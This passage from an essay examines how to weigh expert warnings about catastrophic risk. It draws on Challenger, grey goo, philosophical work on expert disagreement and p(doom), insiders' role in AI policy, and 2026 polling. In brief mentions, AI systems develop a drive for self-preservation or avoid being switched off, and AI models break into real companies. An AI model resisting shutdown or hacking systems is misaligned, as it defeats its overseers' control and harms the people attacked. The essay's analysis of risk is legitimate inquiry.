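The managers' objection was wrong, and they already had the data to show it. The engineers had discussed only the flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found seal damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 of the colder flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Managers said about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers said about 1 in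 100. NASA eventually lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights. The gap between the managers' and engineers' estimates fits MacKenzie's certainty trough better than most of the evidence about AI does.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for NASA's habit of finding seal damage more acceptable each time a shuttle came home with it. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison used her idea to predict a "Challenger disaster" in the security of AI coding agents, because people kept giving them risky access and getting away with it. The comparison is fair because both cases involve a known weakness and a growing record of near misses. It would be unfair to cite Challenger in support of a forecast of extinction, because that forecast has no record comparable to the 24 earlier shuttle flights.

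### Self-copying nanomachines

In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler promoted the idea of tiny "assemblers" that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He also warned how quickly they could multiply. If one assembler copied itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, provided they didn't run out of material and energy. People called this danger "grey goo".

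Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the warning to a much larger audience in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics. Joy was an expert on software, not chemistry, and nobody had yet built an assembler for either man to examine.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work because atoms would stick to the tiny fingers holding them and there is no room for enough fingers. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could make such machines in the foreseeable future. Drexler co-wrote a paper that year arguing that nanoscale factories would not need parts that could copy themselves outside anyone's control. No grey goo has appeared. Caution doesn't explain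 much of this, because governments spent billions on nanotechnology after Joy's article, though mostly on new materials rather than assemblers.

Joy also worried about intelligent robots, which makes his essay an early AI warning. Its nanotechnology forecast failed, which is a reason to distrust his sense of timing. But that failure is weak evidence about AI systems, because they exist and people can test them.

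### What the better warnings had in common

All five warnings included a mechanism for the harm, and Drexler's had the neatest arithmetic. A mechanism helps other people see where to look, but a person can work one out in detail for something that never happens. The warnings differed more in whether anyone could measure an early sign of the harm, and whether people with no stake in the answer could check it.

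| Warning | Mechanism | Early sign people could measure | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic arms race | Rivals repeat physics they already know | Little, because Soviet work was secret | Almost nobody outside the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima |
| Recombinant DNA | Gut bacteria spread dangerous new genes | Whether altered bacteria survived and spread genes | Laboratories in many countries |
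| CFCs | Chlorine destroys ozone again and again | CFCs, chlorine monoxide and ozone in the air | Universities, governments and industry scientists |
| Challenger | Cold seals close too slowly | Soot and worn seals on recovered boosters | NASA and Thiokol, but no independent body before the launch |
| Nanomachines | Copies make more copies | None, without a working assembler | Chemists, who could only dispute the design |

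Investigating a warning helped even when the warning was wrong. Biologists could drop most of their precautions within a few years because they had learned how laboratory bacteria behave. By contrast, Drexler and Smalley were still arguing about principles 17 years after *Engines of Creation*.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism official who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 11, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy, another former security official. They wanted to help leaders recognise a "Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. They group their criteria under four headings:

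1. The warning: people tend to dismiss it if the disaster has never happened before, sounds outlandish or is too big to take in.
2. The decision-makers: they may not understand the subject, or each may think that acting is somebody else's job.
3. The person warning: a likely Cassandra is a proven expert who works from data, questions what colleagues assume and feels personally responsible. Such people are often anxious and can be hard to like.
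4. The critics: they may have money or a career at stake, may want complete certainty, or may say that this is the wrong time to act.

Boisjoly and Rowland fit this description closely, but Joy fits much of it too. He felt responsible, he was anxious, the disaster he warned of was outlandish and without precedent, and some of his critics had careers in nanotechnology. Most of the criteria explain why people ignore a warning, and people ignore false warnings for the same reasons. Proven expertise in the subject and reliance on data are the criteria that bear most on whether a warning is true, and Joy's nanotechnology warning was weak on both.

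Clarke and Eddy also discuss living people who might be Cassandras, including Eliezer Yudkowsky on superintelligence. It was fair to ask whether he was one, but in 2017 he had an argument and very little data. The book's method has a larger flaw, which is that Clarke and Eddy drew their criteria only from past warnings that came true. To learn which traits mark a true warning, they would have had to study false alarms with equal care.

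### Judging a warning that people heeded

If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, the danger may have been imaginary or the precautions may have worked. Suppose a real danger has an 80% chance of causing harm if nobody acts and a 10% chance if people take precautions, while an imaginary danger never causes harm. With precautions, the chance of no harm is 90% if the danger is real and 100% if it is imaginary, so the absence of harm barely helps to distinguish the two. Without precautions, the chances are 20% and 100%, so the absence of harm is good evidence that the danger was imaginary.

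The relaxed rules matter in the DNA case because the safeguards could explain the lack of harm before 1979. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research produced no new epidemic germ by accident, and for most of that time scientists worked under much looser rules. The ozone warning is easier to judge, because the damage appeared before governments had done enough to prevent it.

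Fredrickson, who ran NIH during the dispute, argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, because the scientists there could not have known about it. He is right about whether the biologists acted sensibly in stopping, but the later evidence does count toward whether the danger was real. In 1995, Berg and Singer said that the danger had not been real but that the caution was still worthwhile, since it won public trust and the rules loosened as knowledge grew. Berg had been less sure in March 1977, during the political fight. In an interview quoted by Distillations, he said the pause had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would answer "if I had to do it over again".

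### Why five cases give no base rate

Three of the five warnings were at least partly right, but this doesn't show that 60% of such warnings come true. People remember Boisjoly because Challenger was lost. Engineers who objected to launches that went well are forgotten, and there may have been many of them. Joy and Drexler are unusual in being famous for warning of a danger that has not appeared.

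In 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency and found only four in which governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. That suggests critics cry "false alarm" too readily. But Hansen and Tickner started from the critics' own examples, so their result doesn't show how often a new warning is right. Finding that base rate would require someone to list every public warning that experts gave about their own field in some period, before looking at what happened next.

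The five cases also differ in how much harm was feared. Thiokol's engineers feared for one crew, while Drexler described something that could end life on Earth. Any list of past extinction warnings will contain only ones that haven't come true, because otherwise nobody would be alive to compile it.

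## How should a non-expert weigh conflicting expert testimony?

There is no historical base rate for how often expert warnings turn out to be right, so a voter or senator who wants to know how dangerous AI is has to judge the experts speaking now. Those experts disagree, and a person who can't follow their technical arguments seems to have no way to choose between them.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on experts is usually rational. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer although he had none of the evidence himself. He had good reasons to think that other people had good reasons, and he argued that this was enough. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. One physics paper he describes had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Philosophers use the word "deference" for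 adopting an expert's opinion because the expert holds it, without judging the argument oneself. Someone who never deferred would end up with cruder beliefs than everybody else.

This advice works only when the experts agree. Hardwig conceded that when they are divided, a layperson has no method for deciding and must either suspend judgment or pick a side on grounds that aren't rational. Neither option helps a government much, because doing nothing about AI is also a decision.

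### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, was more hopeful. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use while remaining a novice:

1. the arguments that the rival experts give;
2. the number of other experts who agree with each of them;
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including degrees and prizes;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
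5. their track records.

Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can check from those anyone can check, and the AI debate contains both. A layperson can't tell what a falling pre-training loss implies about the next model, but can think about whether a machine with a goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. When the arguments are too technical, Goldman suggests watching whether one expert keeps answering objections that the other never manages to answer, though he adds that a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are.

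Watching a debate helps less when the two sides know different things and each can accuse the other of being uninformed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 experts in which the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. The safety researchers were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning than the other respondents, but there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so this is weak evidence at best.

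Prizes don't help much here either, because LeCun rejects the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared a Turing Award. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is more useful, because METR judged a specific piece of reasoning and had seen material that the public hadn't.

Goldman's example of bias is a study of research on new cancer drugs. When non-profit organisations paid for the research, 38% of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% when drug companies paid. AI experts have interests on both sides, so a listener has to compare the interests of individual experts. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the experts' agreement will hide it.

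The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice has. Only an astronomer can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked in the same way, and insiders have done fairly well at them, but nobody can build up a track record of correct extinction forecasts.

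Goldman called his own results a cause for "neither elation nor gloom". Some later philosophers are more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) grants that novices will do badly if they try to settle the technical question themselves, but argues that rating the experts won't reliably give them a better judgment either. That is a serious problem for anyone who has to decide which expert is right. A voter or a senator has the easier task of deciding how far testimony should change an estimate they already have.

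### From a warning to a probability

There is a standard rule for this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the listener believed before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is serious than if it isn't.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then issues a warning, and the listener thinks such a warning is three times as likely if the danger is serious as if it is not. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ratios.

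| Kind of warning | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker would probably have warned anyway | 1.2 | 1.2 to 9 | about 12% |
| An ordinary warning from a well-placed expert | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A warning that costs the speaker a lot | 6 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

The first row fits somebody like Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain to issue another warning whether or not the danger is real. It also fits the bare news that "an employee has resigned in alarm", since in a company with thousands of staff, somebody probably would.

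The last row needs more care, because a warning that requires personal sacrifice is mainly evidence that the speaker is worried. In the earlier resignation example, 10% of worried employees and 0.5% of unworried ones would resign in public. If 60% of employees would be worried when the danger is serious and 20% when it isn't, then 6.2% of all employees would resign in the first case and 2.4% in the second. The likelihood ratio for the danger itself is only about 2.6.

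A resignation that required a greater sacrifice wouldn't be much stronger evidence, because with these figures the ratio can never exceed 3 (60% divided by 20%). For the ratio to reach 6, worry would have to be at least six times as common among employees when the danger is serious as when it isn't. Beyond a certain point, then, the size of the sacrifice matters less than how well insiders' fears match the real danger.

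On the same figures, one particular employee's silence lowers the odds of serious danger by only about 4%, because most worried people also keep quiet.

### Why 1,300 signatures are not 1,300 warnings

A listener can multiply the odds of extinction by a fixed factor for each new warning only if the warnings are independent of one another, and they aren't. If each warning multiplied the listener's odds by three, ten of them would raise a 10% estimate to above 99.9%. Counting each of the more than 1,300 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* this way would leave almost no doubt, even though the letter wasn't a vote on the probability of extinction.

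Goldman illustrates the problem with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a listener has heard the guru, hearing from his followers adds nothing, however many there are. Even when a follower agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, her agreement adds nothing if she is just as likely to agree when he is wrong as when he is right. A listener therefore needs to know whether the second person would have caught the first one's mistake.

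A second person's agreement adds weight to a claim if they have evidence of their own, as a second eyewitness or laboratory would, or if they have looked hard for a flaw in the first person's reasons and found none. An engineer who signed a warning because of something she saw in her own team's tests therefore adds much more to the list of signatories than someone who signed because their colleagues had.

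Statisticians have a formula for how much shared error shrinks a crowd. If *n* people give estimates, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the effective number of independent opinions is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group of n people whose errors have correlation r provides the equivalent of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. This number falls from n when their errors are unrelated (r = 0) to 1 when they all make the same mistake (r = 1). For 1,300 people, it is about 10 when r is 0.1 and about 3 when r is 0.3.

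The number also levels off quite early. At r = 0.1, ten people are worth about five independent opinions, and no crowd, however large, is worth more than ten. Doubling the list to 2,600 names would hardly have changed the evidence.

This calculation makes the strong assumptions that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair of people is equally correlated, and that the listener takes a plain average of numerical estimates. But a signature is a yes or a no, and people who share an office are presumably more correlated with each other than with people at a rival firm. Both values of r are also guesses. The formula is still a good guide to where more evidence would come from. If employees are correlated at 0.3 with each other but not at all with another group, a modest number of people from that group could double the effective total, while another thousand employees would add almost nothing.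 A listener should therefore pay more attention when a professor in Beijing, a forecaster and an engineer at Google agree than when more employees of one company sign.

The number of experts on each side can also mislead in the sceptics' favour. Goldman notes that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice would still have no good reason to side with them, because a small group whose members are reliable and think for themselves can outweigh a large one. Polls showing that most AI researchers worry about something other than extinction can be discounted in the same way as the letters.

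### When equals disagree

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are about as equally qualified as experts get. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, they have read the same research, and each has heard the others' arguments many times. Philosophers have debated for two decades what such equals should believe when they disagree.

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) starts with two friends who each work out in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Christensen thinks it obvious that each should now lose confidence in their own answer and treat the two figures as about equally likely. He thinks much the same about two forecasters with equal records who study the same weather data, when one gives a 55% chance of rain and the other gives 45%.

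Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the general rule, which he calls the equal weight view. In his example, two people judge a long series of horse races and never learn which horses won. If one of them were entitled to be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, after enough disagreements he could conclude that he was a much better judge than the other without checking a single result, which is absurd.

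Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, thinks the equal weight view is false. One of his objections is that it lets people make badly reasoned beliefs reasonable just by averaging them. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, but two careless people arrive at 60% and 80%. Under the equal weight view, they can reasonably split the difference and settle on 70%, although neither had a good reason to go above 20%. Kelly prefers the total evidence view, on which a reasonable person weighs the original evidence together with the fact that a peer disagrees. Whoever read the evidence correctly may then move less than whoever misread it.

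The equal weight view is also awkward to hold, as Weatherson (2013) argues in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, because not everyone believes it. Anyone who does has to become less sure of it as soon as they meet a capable philosopher who doesn't. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in his view than it allows.

Elga explains why real disputes, unlike the restaurant case, don't end in compromise. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann already thinks Beth gets most related questions wrong. She therefore doesn't regard Beth as an equal on abortion, however clever Beth is, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position.

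AI seems to fit this pattern. Field found that experts' opinions fall into two clusters. People who think future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tend to think that people can always switch them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tend to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. An expert in one cluster can dismiss an expert in the other as wrong about all the related questions. That would help explain why four months of argument in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed so few minds.

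Unlike Ann, a non-expert has no set of technical opinions that would give them reason to trust one side less. If they have no other reason to rank Bengio or LeCun above the other, they should adopt a view somewhere between the two. Kelly's view gives them no easy way to favor one side, since they can't tell who read the evidence correctly. But they can reasonably be wary of anyone on either side who is nearly certain while equally qualified people disagree.

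A non-expert who splits the difference between conflicting expert estimates must still choose how to average them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people, the two sides' estimates were 20% and 0.12%. The plain average is about 10%. Averaging the odds geometrically, which treats a tenfold difference the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top, gives 1.7%. These results differ by a factor of six, and splitting the difference provides no basis for choosing between them.

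### Is p(doom) fit to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as normal technology, would disregard all these numbers, at least in government policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by reasoning from a theory both accept. Insurers have data on thousands of car accidents, and astronomers have records of many small asteroid impacts and the physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has anything comparable for human extinction by AI, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

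Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions wouldn't show whose feelings to trust. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousand times. The two are indistinguishable on ordinary questions. Telling them apart confidently by their scores would take something like a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion under another common scoring rule. Pooling many forecasters doesn't help if they all lean the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they do, because people who fear AI are drawn to studying it. They also think that a democratic government owes its citizens reasons rather than guesses when it restricts what they may do.

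Much of this argument is right. A minister who treats the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys like an actuary's estimate is making a mistake. But the estimate's unreliability doesn't mean the risk is low. The thought experiment shows only that worried forecasters might be exaggerating a tiny risk without anyone being able to tell. If the true figure were 5%, both imaginary forecasters would still give 5%.

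Governments also can't avoid the question by refusing to write down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which, as a reader commented under their essay, is a judgment about the quantity they consider unknowable. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader reasonably asked whether such policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

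Supporters of forecasting add that without numbers, experts must rely on words like "unlikely", which one listener takes to mean 1% and another 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that numbers confuse people too. Lina Khan, while she chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure they consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Both sides have a point, and the sensible compromise is to give the number together with the reasoning behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to do this, and they don't object to forecasts of nearer-term developments, such as AI's effect on jobs.

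### Acting on a small probability

A 1% chance of a bad enough outcome can justify major precautions. Households insure against fires that will almost certainly not happen. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, multiplied by the about 8 billion people alive, amounts to some 30 million expected deaths.

However, a policy removes only part of the risk and has costs, so whether it is worth adopting depends on how high the risk is. Two invented policies illustrate this, with each life valued at $1 million. A safety-testing programme that costs $80 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is above 0.01%. A long worldwide halt to AI development cuts the risk by half but costs $200 trillion in lost growth and delayed medicine, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 5%.

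The testing programme is worth its cost on the superforecasters' estimate, the AI experts' 3% or Hubinger's 10%, so a government can adopt it without deciding who is right. Whether the halt is worth its cost depends on which expert one believes, and the typical answer in the AI Impacts surveys is exactly the break-even point. Unreliable probabilities can therefore justify cheap measures, but they are a poor basis for very expensive ones, especially if the measure might backfire, for example by leaving the technology to whoever ignores the ban.

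An old objection to reasoning from small chances of huge losses is that it has no natural stopping point. Some people who worry about extinction count everyone who might ever be born. If that comes to 10 million billion people, cutting the risk by one part in a billion saves 10 million expected lives, and cutting it by one part in a trillion still saves 10,000. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then claim the whole budget. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. The same reasoning can also be used against slowing AI down, since someone can always imagine a future plague that humanity fails to cure because of the delay.

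One way to keep tiny probabilities of huge losses from dominating a decision is to count only people who are alive now. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 8 billion lives is then an expected loss of less than a hundredth of one life, which is too small to require action. But many people care whether humanity has a future, and this rule gives that no weight. Another way is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and a large danger can be excluded if someone describes it as a hundred small ones. It may be better to ask what evidence would raise or lower the estimated probability, and to set aside any danger for which nobody can name such evidence. Loss of control passes that test, since both groups in the study of 22 people named results that would change their estimates.

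Whatever the rule, the objection is much stronger against one chance in a trillion than against one in a hundred. People wear seat belts and governments stockpile vaccines against dangers less likely than one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would call for drastic measures, so they dispute the estimate itself.

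## How much say should insiders have in public decisions?

Two people can agree about the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to take it. Suppose an alignment researcher convinces everyone that training a certain model carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and would bring a treatment for Alzheimer's disease five years sooner. Someone whose mother has the disease may want to go ahead, while someone with young children may not. The researcher's expertise can be a good reason to believe her about the danger, but it doesn't entitle her to more say than anyone else over whether it is acceptable.

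### The technical and political sides of a decision

Collins and Evans, the sociologists who distinguished contributory from interactional expertise, also asked who should take part in technical decisions that affect the public. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) starts from the dilemma that a government risks paralysis if it puts such decisions to the widest possible vote, and public opposition if it leaves them to experts.

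In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) divide each decision into a technical phase and a political phase. The technical phase produces knowledge about the world, and people qualify for it through relevant skill or experience. The political phase settles preferences and priorities, and anyone with a stake in the outcome has a right to take part, in person or through a representative. The two phases can happen at the same time. In a democracy the political phase takes priority, so a government may reject expert advice, but it must not misrepresent what the experts said or how far they agreed.

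AI researchers belong in both phases. Evan Hubinger speaks as an expert when he says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If he also said what governments should do about it, he would be speaking as a citizen, with the same stake in survival as everyone else. Collins and Evans apply this distinction strictly, counting scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary members of the public.

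They also think some people without degrees belong in the technical phase. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 contaminated pastures in Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes, soil and plants. The scientists also needed to know how sheep farming worked on those hills, but they left out the local farmers, who knew. Similarly, a company that tests whether its chatbot is safe for suicidal people should probably consult someone who has worked on a crisis line.

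A government can also act on a danger that most researchers consider unlikely. Collins and colleagues imagine that physicists have rejected a claim that strong gravitational waves exist, but that such waves, if real, might cause cancer near power lines. Politicians might then reasonably take the claim more seriously, though physicists would have no reason to think it more probable. Similarly, a government can justify precautions against extinction from AI without assuming the risk is higher than the 5% estimate in the AI Impacts surveys.

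### The case for a larger role

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in a television interview in May 2023 that AI companies should set reasonable limits first and governments should build regulation around them. He said that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible and that nobody in government could get the rules right.

He has a point about technical detail. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By Dario Amodei's figures from 2023, training algorithms become twice as efficient about every year, so after three years a company could match a model at that threshold with an eighth of the computing power and stay below the threshold. Someone who trains models would notice this problem sooner than most legislators.

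Another reason is that politicians often have to decide before scientists agree, as Collins and Evans point out, so they must choose which experts to trust before anyone knows who is right. AI models may also have changed by the time a law takes effect.

The 2024 Right to Warn letter based its case on AI companies' secrecy. It argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable. The letter asked for freedom to speak, which is a much smaller request than Schmidt's.

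### The case against

Many of the people who gave warnings don't want insiders to make the decisions. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the pause letter, which states that decisions such as whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Samuel Bowman also wanted people outside the technical field to take the lead.

The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter argued that people whom AI already affects should have a say, including migrants under automated surveillance, artists whose work had been taken by companies, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI models produce. O'Donovan and colleagues want a public dialogue and think that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists have too much power to set its terms. They found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same three main harms from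 a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. This makes it hard to argue that ordinary people know too little to take part.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies because they worry about concentrated power. A company can also gain power less visibly, by treating a political choice as a technical one. Collins and colleagues illustrate this with the Brent Spar, an oil installation that campaigners stopped Shell from sinking in the Atlantic. All sides of the technical debate eventually agreed that sinking it would have done less ecological damage than dismantling it on land. Collins and colleagues argue that keeping the sea free of waste is a legitimate political aim, but that nobody should disguise it as a finding about pollution.

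The same problem arose when Anthropic changed its threshold for new weapons from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Whether a model has crossed either threshold is a technical question, but by choosing the threshold, Anthropic also made a political decision for everyone about how much help a company may give to people who want to make a new weapon.

The arguments for a larger role justify consulting insiders early, giving them a large part in designing tests, and listening closely to what they think the results mean, but not Schmidt's further step of letting companies set the limits. The argument from speed is an especially weak reason to give companies that authority, because they set the pace that governments can't keep up with.

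### What the warnings changed in government

By the autumn of 2023, politicians were discussing extinction from AI in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud to the Parliament. That sentence came from the warnings, though politicians would surely have paid attention to AI after ChatGPT anyway.

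At the Bletchley summit that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, though the agreement was not binding. Britain and the United States each announced a testing institute, and other countries followed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to their models before and after release.

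Some of this didn't last. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The next month his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, though the testing continued.

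By 2026 the Trump administration was intervening more forcefully than Biden's had. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that this is a licensing system in practice.

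The warnings of 2023 probably don't deserve credit for any of this, since officials could by then see for themselves how good the models had become at hacking. The arrangement moves some authority from companies to an elected government. But in early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot check whether officials are representing the experts' advice honestly, which is the one duty that Collins and colleagues place on a government that overrules experts.

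### What the public thinks

Most Americans share the concern, though they don't trust the executives who have voiced it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. And 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

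AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

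About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver said his main worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. Someone can think AI is developing too fast without having extinction in mind.

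The exact figures depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. All five still showed more negative views than positive ones.

Older polls make it doubtful that the warnings frightened people, even though these polls came out just after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the public debate that followed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already held that opinion in February 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew recorded another 16% as unsure, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC sample picked an answer. But they give no sign of a large change over the seven months.

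Americans' concern about extinction from AI hasn't risen steadily with the warnings. In April 2023, after the pause letter but before Geoffrey Hinton left Google, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race, and 46% said they were. The figure was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so something else must help explain the difference.

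The best evidence that the warnings affected public opinion is a jump between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52%. It has barely moved since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). But the famous warnings and the spread of ChatGPT both came in that interval, and a yearly poll can't separate their effects. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has the same problem. It reports a poll from September 18 to 21, and that month people heard from Coxon and also heard about AI models breaking into real companies. Public concern can also affect how much coverage warnings get, because editors give them more space when readers are already worried.

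### Do extinction stories distract people?

Researchers can separate these causes with an experiment in which they choose who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in February, May and June 2024 with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in May. The experiments were designed to test a complaint the editors of *Nature* made in 2023, that talk of a future doomsday distracts from the harm AI does today.

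Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

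The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when those who had read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so some striking results were likely to arise by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In June, with more participants, those who had read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

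This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. The experiments could not test whether years of such headlines would have that effect, or whether ministers who spend time on extinction risk have less time for other issues.

Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too harsh, because a person can care about an issue that ranks third. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking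 about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaign groups, so they were looking for the risks that mobilise people, which may not be the most serious ones.

### Can a warning change minds in an evening?

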